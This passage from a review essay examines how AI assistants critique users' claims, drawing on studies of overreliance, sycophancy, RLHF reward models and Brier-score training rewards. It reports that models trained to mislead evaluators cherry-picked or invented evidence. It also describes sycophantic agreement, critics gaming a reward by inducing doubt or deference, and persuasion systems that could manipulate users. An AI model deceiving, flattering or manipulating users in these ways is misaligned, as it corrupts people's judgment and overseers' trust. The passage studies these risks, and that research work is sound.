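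A second group received a direct recommendation, a third received an analysis of the evidence for and against each price band, and a fourth worked without AI. The AI was right about 80% of the houses. Both the recommendation and the analysis made people more accurate than those who worked alone. The group that received the critique was not significantly more or less accurate than any other group.

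| | Recommendation | Critique of the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's view when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Failed to follow it when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |

The critique reduced overreliance by 12.7 points but made people miss 7.9 points more of the AI's correct answers. If *a* is the share of houses that the AI gets right, then replacing the recommendation with the critique changes accuracy by at most:

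> (1 − *a*) × 12.7 − *a* × 7.9 points

At 80% accuracy, that is a loss of about 4 points. The critique could do better only if the AI were right less than about 62% of the time, and it might not do better even then, because a person who rejects one wrong price band may choose another. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to a worse AI in the same way. Each participant saw only two wrong predictions while using the AI, so the estimate of overreliance is fairly rough.

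Practice with the critique didn't make people significantly better at judging houses without help. They found it more demanding than the recommendation, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer said they would have preferred to be told the AI's prediction. The reduction in overreliance appeared only among people who knew more about the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. These subgroups were small, but the results fit the idea that people need some knowledge to use a criticism.

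### Questions about the AI's answer

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six additions to an AI's advice on choosing meals for people with diabetes: a written explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, a request for the user's own confidence, questions about the AI's suggestion, and a chart of how often the user and the AI had been right. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw it again with one of the additions.

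The questions didn't significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302), but showing the AI's confidence did (p = 0.004). With 18 people per design, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the questions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the written or the visual explanation helped, and about whether the questions or the chart reduced trust, so only the larger patterns are worth relying on.

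Its counts of how people responded to the AI's answer are more useful. The AI was right in 1,674 of 2,160 cases, or 77.5%. When it was wrong, 94 of the 203 judgments that had been correct became incorrect, a harmful reversal rate of 46%. When it was right, 200 of the 481 judgments that had been incorrect became correct, or 42%. Overall accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%, well below the 77.5% people would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. The AI also made more of its mistakes on questions that people found harder. People were right beforehand 71% of the time on the questions the AI got right, but only 42% of the time on those it got wrong, which made its errors harder for them to catch.

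Wrong AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with AI available hardly ever did. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the problem but did not remove it.

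The experiments that compare styles mostly miss this kind of harm because they score which answer people choose. A question that leads someone to say "I'm not sure" gets little credit, even when that is the most sensible response.

### The best help depends on the task

Cohen and colleagues compared ways of supporting an AI's answer, not critique styles, but their results are another reason to distrust a single ranking. They tested people on visual puzzles and logic questions, and the AI was right 60% of the time on both. Adding an AI-written explanation to the answer improved people's scores on the logic questions but not on the puzzles. On the puzzles, a heatmap of the important parts of the image and a list of probabilities made no significant difference either. On the logic questions, people given the AI-written explanation scored 17 points higher than people given an expert's explanation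 and 25.5 points higher than people given probabilities.

The AI-written explanation also helped people catch the AI's mistakes on the logic questions. They rejected its wrong answer and found the right one 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. A flaw in a verbal argument may be easier to spot when the argument is written out, whereas people still have to check a description of a visual pattern against the picture. But the two experiments also used different models, and each group had only 20 people, so the task may not fully explain the difference in results. The probabilities, for example, helped little on the logic questions because the model often gave wrong answers a high probability.

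### Evidence when the AI is unsure

An assistant can use different styles for different claims. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that decides alone when its confidence is high and asks people when it is low. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. For each sentence, the system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a rating, repeating the whole process 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common rating.

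The AI was correct on 87.7% of all the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was correct on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better than the AI, with 71.3% correct compared to 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance on the 280 sentences. Showing only search results and quotations worked best. It helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong, and it raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made raters rely on the AI too much. As the raters gained experience, however, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the forms that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

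### What the comparisons have in common

| Study | Styles compared | Task | AI accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabouri and colleagues | Key fact, stepwise reasoning, questions and five others | General-knowledge claims | No live AI; key facts correct | Facts and stepwise reasoning helped most; questions didn't help |
| Ma and colleagues | Recommendation, analysis, devil's advocacy | Sorting news | 90% or 65% | Recommendation won at 90% and lost its lead at 65% |
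| Tian and colleagues | Recommendation, analysis, critique of the user's reasons | House prices | 80% | Critique cut overreliance but didn't improve accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Questions and five other additions to an answer | Meals for diabetes | 77.5% | Confidence figures helped; questions had no clear effect |
| Cohen and colleagues | Bare answer, explanations, probabilities, heatmaps | Visual puzzles and logic | 60% | No clear winner on puzzles; AI explanations won on logic |
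| Jain and colleagues | Ten forms, from evidence alone to a full verdict | Checking AI-written sentences | 60.5% where the AI was unsure | Evidence alone worked best |

Direct answers do best when the AI is clearly more accurate than the user, and lose their advantage when it isn't. Only Ma and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy to test this, though the house-price trade-off and the results on uncertain sentences also suggest it. How accurate the AI must be depends on how well people do alone. An AI that was right 60% of the time more than doubled people's scores on visual puzzles, because they got only about a quarter right alone. Another that was right 65% of the time was worse than its users at sorting news.

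In two of the experiments, AI that opposed or criticised the user reduced overreliance, but users also missed more correct answers. Questions did not significantly improve accuracy in either of the experiments in this section that included them. But they did better than explanations in the 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, where people only had to spot a flaw in a statement they were shown. Much of that difference is probably due to whether users already had the facts they needed, but no experiment has varied this while keeping the questions the same.

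Jain and colleagues provide the main support for the finding that an assistant should switch from a verdict to bare evidence when it is unsure, and the only support for the warning that the benefit of such help can fade with practice. Their system needed a confidence score that matched how often it was right. The AI in the logic experiment had no such score, and an assistant without one would have no reliable way to determine when to switch.

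All of these tasks had known answers, and few participants probably cared much about house prices or the history of nitrogen. When a claim is unsettled, nobody yet knows how often the AI is right, so an assistant would have to judge from the quality of the evidence whether a direct answer is justified. On a question of value, such as whether masks should be compulsory on buses, it can apply the rule only to the factual parts of the dispute.

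## Training an assistant to criticise well

Preference training rewards the responses that raters like best, so it teaches criticism poorly if people prefer to hear that they are right. Users rated an AI that promoted conspiracy theories above one that debunked them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave higher ratings to sycophantic replies, which agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and were more eager to use the models that gave them again.

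In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

### What agreement does to wrong beliefs

Bo and colleagues also tested how sycophancy affects people's beliefs. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, one with a more sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the misconceptions in the student's messages. The researchers told the more sycophantic chatbot to go along with the misconceptions, while the other had no such instruction and usually corrected them. Before and after using each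 chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

| | More sycophantic | Less sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the program (100% = all faults fixed) | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Interactions that showed overreliance | 47.4% | 3% |
| Beliefs that were wrong at first | No significant improvement | Significant improvement |
| Beliefs that were right at first | No significant change | No significant change |

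The less sycophantic chatbot mainly changed how sure students were. The number of statements they got right didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots. The chatbots differed in accuracy as well as agreeableness, since going along with a misconception usually means giving bad advice.

Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 didn't notice the sycophancy. Some thought the sycophantic chatbot had done worse because they had asked it worse questions. A developer relying on these ratings would have had little reason to choose the chatbot that helped the students.

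Sycophancy also affects how people judge personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts in which most outside readers thought the user was in the wrong. People who got a sycophantic reply rated themselves as more in the right than people who got a critical one. However, the opinion of outside readers is a weaker standard than a known answer.

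An assistant can mislead by agreeing even if everything it writes is true. Batista and Griffiths showed this with a game in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule. Suppose someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", but the rule is "any three even numbers". If a chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example, the player takes it as support for the guess, even though it fits both rules and can't show which is right. Even a perfectly rational player would become more confident in a wrong guess if they assumed the chatbot chose its examples without regard to that guess.

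In one experiment, 557 people tried to find the rule in a number game over three rounds with GPT-5.1. Only 5.9% found it when the chatbot behaved normally, about the same as when it was instructed to confirm their guesses (8.4%). The share rose to 29.5% when the examples were random even numbers, but was only about half that (14.1%) when they were chosen to contradict the player's guess. A number game is very different from a dispute about vaccines, but the result suggests that an assistant should choose evidence because it is representative, not because it opposes the user.

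### How preference training makes agreement more common

Developers usually can't ask people to rate every response, so they train a reward model to predict the ratings and then train the assistant to score well with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes an assistant agree more often with false beliefs. In the simplest case, where all agreeing responses get one score and all correcting responses get another, the result is:

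> odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the reward model's score for agreeing with a false belief minus its score for correcting it, and β is how strongly training pushes the model toward high-scoring responses. If a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, training raises that rate to about 40% when β × gap is 1 and lowers it to about 8% when β × gap is −1. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which response the reward model scores higher. A model that almost never agreed before training will change little either way.

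Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the top-scoring response from larger and larger sets, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

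They propose subtracting a penalty whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement. In the example above, the penalty equals the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that existed before training. To apply it, a developer must also know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, which is hard when a response supports a belief only through its choice of emphasis. An assistant could also escape the penalty by being vague, which wouldn't help someone who needs criticism.

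### Answers that only look right

Graders can also reward confident errors that they fail to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common kind of preference training.) Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but the share of its wrong answers that human evaluators accepted, with three minutes per question, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence and built consistent arguments on it.

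These figures now look unreliable as a guide to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and instead learned to sound correct. With complete stories, a newer model and some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

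Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that the danger depends heavily on what the grader can check. A grader needs the story to reward the right answer and, without it, can only reward a good argument. Someone rating a critique of an unfamiliar medical claim often can't check the answer either.

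### Paying for better judgment

*Position* (2026), a paper on what developers should train models towards, argues for judging advice by results chosen in advance, such as whether patients recovered, and not by whether raters liked it. For a disputed claim, the obvious result to measure is whether the user's judgment improved. A training signal based on this would work as follows:

1. The user states the probability that a claim is true, before the assistant has written anything.
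2. The assistant criticises the claim.
3. The user states the probability again.
4. The training program compares both probabilities with the known answer and rewards the assistant for the fall in the Brier score, the squared distance from the truth.

> reward = (first probability − outcome)² − (second probability − outcome)²

Suppose the user goes from 0.7 to 0.4. If the claim is false, the reward is 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33. If it is true, the reward is 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. A reward for persuasion would treat the two cases alike:

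| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for better judgment | +0.33 | −0.27 |
| Reward for lowering belief | +0.30 | +0.30 |

Researchers already train models with persuasion rewards. In PersuadeGym, part of *UserRL* (2025), a model argues with a simulated user who holds a strong opinion on a controversial statement, and its reward depends on how many steps the user moves towards disagreement. The system in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) estimates the other party's belief during a conversation and rewards each increase. It adds a bonus of 3 if they accept the proposal in the end and a penalty of 3 if they reject it. Such systems may be useful for studying negotiation, but they reward a model for persuading the user even when the user is right.

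The Brier-based reward also discourages overshooting. If a share *q* of similar claims turn out to be true, the average reward is:

> average reward = (first probability − *q*)² − (second probability − *q*)²

The average reward is highest when the user's final confidence matches *q*, the probability the evidence supports. Suppose *q* is 60% and the user starts at 95%. Lowering their confidence to 60% gives the assistant an average reward of 0.12, while lowering it to 20% gives −0.04. The assistant can therefore earn a reward by making a user less confident when the evidence warrants it.

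In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 to write a paragraph on a topic, which a reader then used to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Like the Brier score, it is best on average when the reader's probabilities are right. The model learned to write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". Human readers' forecasts were better calibrated with this model than with one trained only to be factually correct, and their accuracy was similar. The improvement carried over to science questions in tests with simulated readers.

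But the readers were told to ignore what they already knew, and trivia questions seldom arouse strong feelings. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on its readers' forecasts, but not that such a model would help people who have already made up their minds. Band and colleagues also scored only the final forecast. Scoring the change from the user's starting forecast would show whether the assistant helped or the user already knew the answer. It wouldn't alter which reply is best for a given user, because the starting forecast is fixed.

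### How the reward could go wrong

A critic rewarded for reducing the squared error of users' probability estimates could get a small reward just by making everyone doubtful. If users start by giving every claim a 0.7 probability of being true and half the claims are false, a critic that always moves them to 0.5 gets 0.04 per claim without knowing anything about the claims. A critic that knew the answers and convinced everyone would get 0.29. Developers should therefore compare a trained critic's reward with that of a critic that always moves users to 0.5, rather than with zero, and include many true claims.

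The reward also doesn't depend on how the user got to the right answer. An assistant that invented a study to convince someone that surgical-mask material filters better than cotton would get the same reward as one that cited a real measurement. The user would hold a correct belief for a false reason, which could mislead them about the next claim. Developers would need to check separately that the critique's statements are true and that it doesn't omit important evidence.

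Training usually takes far more conversations than a developer can run with people, so much of it would use simulated users. The critic might then learn arguments that sway simulated users but not real ones. Band and colleagues used a simulated reader, but they limited how far the trained model could drift from its original behaviour and tested it on people afterwards. Their approach was relatively safe because the reader mostly had to find stated answers and probabilities in a paragraph. Predicting how a committed sceptic will respond to an argument is much harder, and language models often overestimate the effect of arguments. A developer could regularly test the critic on a separate group of real users and stop training when the simulated gains no longer appear in that group.

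It is harder to check whether the training transfers to open questions. If all the training claims are settled, the assistant does best by pushing users' probabilities close to 0 or 1, and it might do the same on questions where the evidence is mixed. Forecasting questions would help, because the assistant would have to use the evidence available before the outcome and would be penalised heavily for misplaced certainty. Questions of value have no outcome to put into the formula. Marking "masks should be compulsory on buses" as true, for example, would train the assistant to campaign for that view.

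Finally, the simplest way for an assistant to earn the reward may be to get users to defer to it. If the assistant is usually right, giving only a verdict will lower the Brier score about as fast as anything else, even if users learn nothing.

### Adding a delayed test

A delayed test would reward the assistant for how well users judge claims without it. Users would judge one set of claims before they start using the assistant and a different set some weeks afterwards, both times unaided. The second set has to be new because people tend to find a claim more believable just from having seen it before, as Churina and colleagues point out.

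An experiment with medical images suggests that the two tests can favour different assistants. For *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed a type of cell linked to cancer. After practising alone, they practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and then worked alone again. The AI's answers were the same for everyone, but its displayed confidence varied:

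| What the AI displayed | Calibration error before | Change when working alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities, too low for its accuracy | 0.063 | −0.020 |
| Probabilities that matched its accuracy | 0.062 | Almost none |
| Categories only | 0.067 | Almost none |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. People started out very overconfident, and a confident AI gave them no example of doubt to copy. Their accuracy rose by 3–4 points with every display, so the cautious one helped mostly by making their confidence less extreme. While the AI was present, though, people would have got a better Brier score by copying the display whose confidence matched the AI's accuracy. A developer who rewarded only immediate improvement would probably have picked a display that did not improve people's calibration.

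The final test in that experiment was not delayed by weeks. Also, an assistant that understates its confidence is not being entirely honest with its users. Honest ways of showing doubt, such as explaining which cases are hard, would be better.

Delayed tests are also slow, and each user provides one noisy score after dozens of replies, so it is hard to tell which replies helped. These tests therefore seem better suited to choosing between a few finished versions of an assistant than to rewarding individual replies.

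### Training critics and debaters

Developers have been training models to criticise for several years, mostly to help people check other models' work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, and people who read its critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) did the same for computer code. Reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, a habit that training would encourage if it rewarded a critic only for finding faults. People working with the model reported nonexistent bugs less often than the model did alone.

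In a debate, an opponent can expose an invented fault. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates about long stories against copies of themselves. Training a lone advocate to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues had likewise found that persuasiveness helped AI judges only when someone was arguing back.

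An opponent may help partly because people don't allow enough for how an advocate selects its evidence. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) includes this weakness in a mathematical model of a person who questions a highly capable AI. The person updates sensibly on each argument but neglects how it was selected, much like the players in the number game.

These results are still far from showing how to train an assistant for contested claims. The critics looked for errors in summaries and code, and the trained debaters argued before AI judges. Debates between models not trained to debate have helped people judge contested claims, so a natural next experiment would be to test trained debaters on the same claims with human judges.

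### What developers ask of their models

In their published rules, developers ask for much of what the Brier-based reward would measure. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI wants its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version. That version has rules on objectivity and on presenting different perspectives, and it forbids lying and helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

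OpenAI's rules on objectivity and perspectives are "user-level", and the company says users and developers can override most of its guidelines. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided steelman or a devil's advocate. That seems right, since someone who asks for one side knows they are getting one side.

Under Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should be accurate and balanced on political topics, and should not be sycophantic or encourage reliance that isn't in the user's interest. By this standard, a user can rely on Claude for code they don't want to learn to write, but a user who has said they want to improve should get help that teaches them. The same distinction applies to people who want a claim checked and people who want to learn how to check one.

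Rules like these describe a developer's aims, and the models may fall short of them. Churina and colleagues cite a test that scored assistants on six kinds of support for users' agency. Encouraging learning was among the weakest, and even the best model got less than half the possible marks for it. When a false claim appeared next to the user's question, assistants typically neither repeated it nor pointed out that it was false.

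Study modes let users choose to be taught. OpenAI's study mode gives students guiding questions, hints and step-by-step explanations instead of a finished answer. Because the mode is optional, it doesn't force a lesson on someone who only wants to know whether a rumour is true. But the people who would benefit most from practice may be the least likely to turn it on, and chatbots that ask questions have not yet been shown to make people better at judging new claims.

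### One default style or several

An assistant could criticise every claim in the same way, for example with a verdict, the main evidence and a link. Users would learn what to expect, and researchers could test that one style thoroughly. It would also be easy to check that supporters and opponents of a mask rule got the same treatment. The assistant wouldn't need to guess anything about the user.

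No style of critique has worked best everywhere, because what helps depends on how accurate the assistant is and how much the user knows. An adaptive assistant would first work out whether the claim is settled, unsettled or a matter of values, then how good its evidence is, and then what the user wants. If a user asked whether surgical-mask material filters better than cotton, the assistant would answer and give the measurements. If the user added that they were preparing for a debate, it would also offer the best case for cotton. If the user asked whether buses should require masks, it would check the facts and let the user decide.

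Such an assistant will sometimes misjudge what kind of claim it is criticising. It creates false balance when it treats a settled question as open, and it lectures when it treats a question of value as settled. When it can't tell the kind of claim, a fixed default is safer.

A more serious worry is that to choose a critique that will help a particular person, an assistant has to predict how they will respond, and the same prediction would help it manipulate them. The persuasion system that tracks the other party's belief during a conversation already does part of this prediction. A developer could turn a system that improves judgment into one that promotes a product or a candidate by changing only the reward. Even the Brier-based reward gives power to whoever decides which answers count as correct, because the assistant will learn to move people towards those answers whether or not they are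 right.

It therefore matters what the assistant adapts to. It can openly mention the kind of claim, the strength of the evidence and the user's stated aim, for example by saying "The evidence here is mixed, so I'll give you both sides." A user who disagrees can then ask for something else. By contrast, inferences about someone's politics, anxieties or loneliness mostly help an assistant find out what will influence that person. Some cases are borderline, such as how much a user already knows. An assistant needs to know this to ask a question the user can answer, but it can often find out by asking them.

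Developers can test whether an assistant keeps to these limits by sending it the same claim from simulated users who differ only in their politics. The replies may reasonably address different arguments, but the verdict, the stated confidence and the important evidence should stay the same. Developers can also swap the sides of a dispute to see whether, for example, the assistant questions a supporter of a mask rule as hard as it questions an opponent. These tests need no human participants, unlike a trial of whether people's judgment improves, so developers could repeat them after each retraining.
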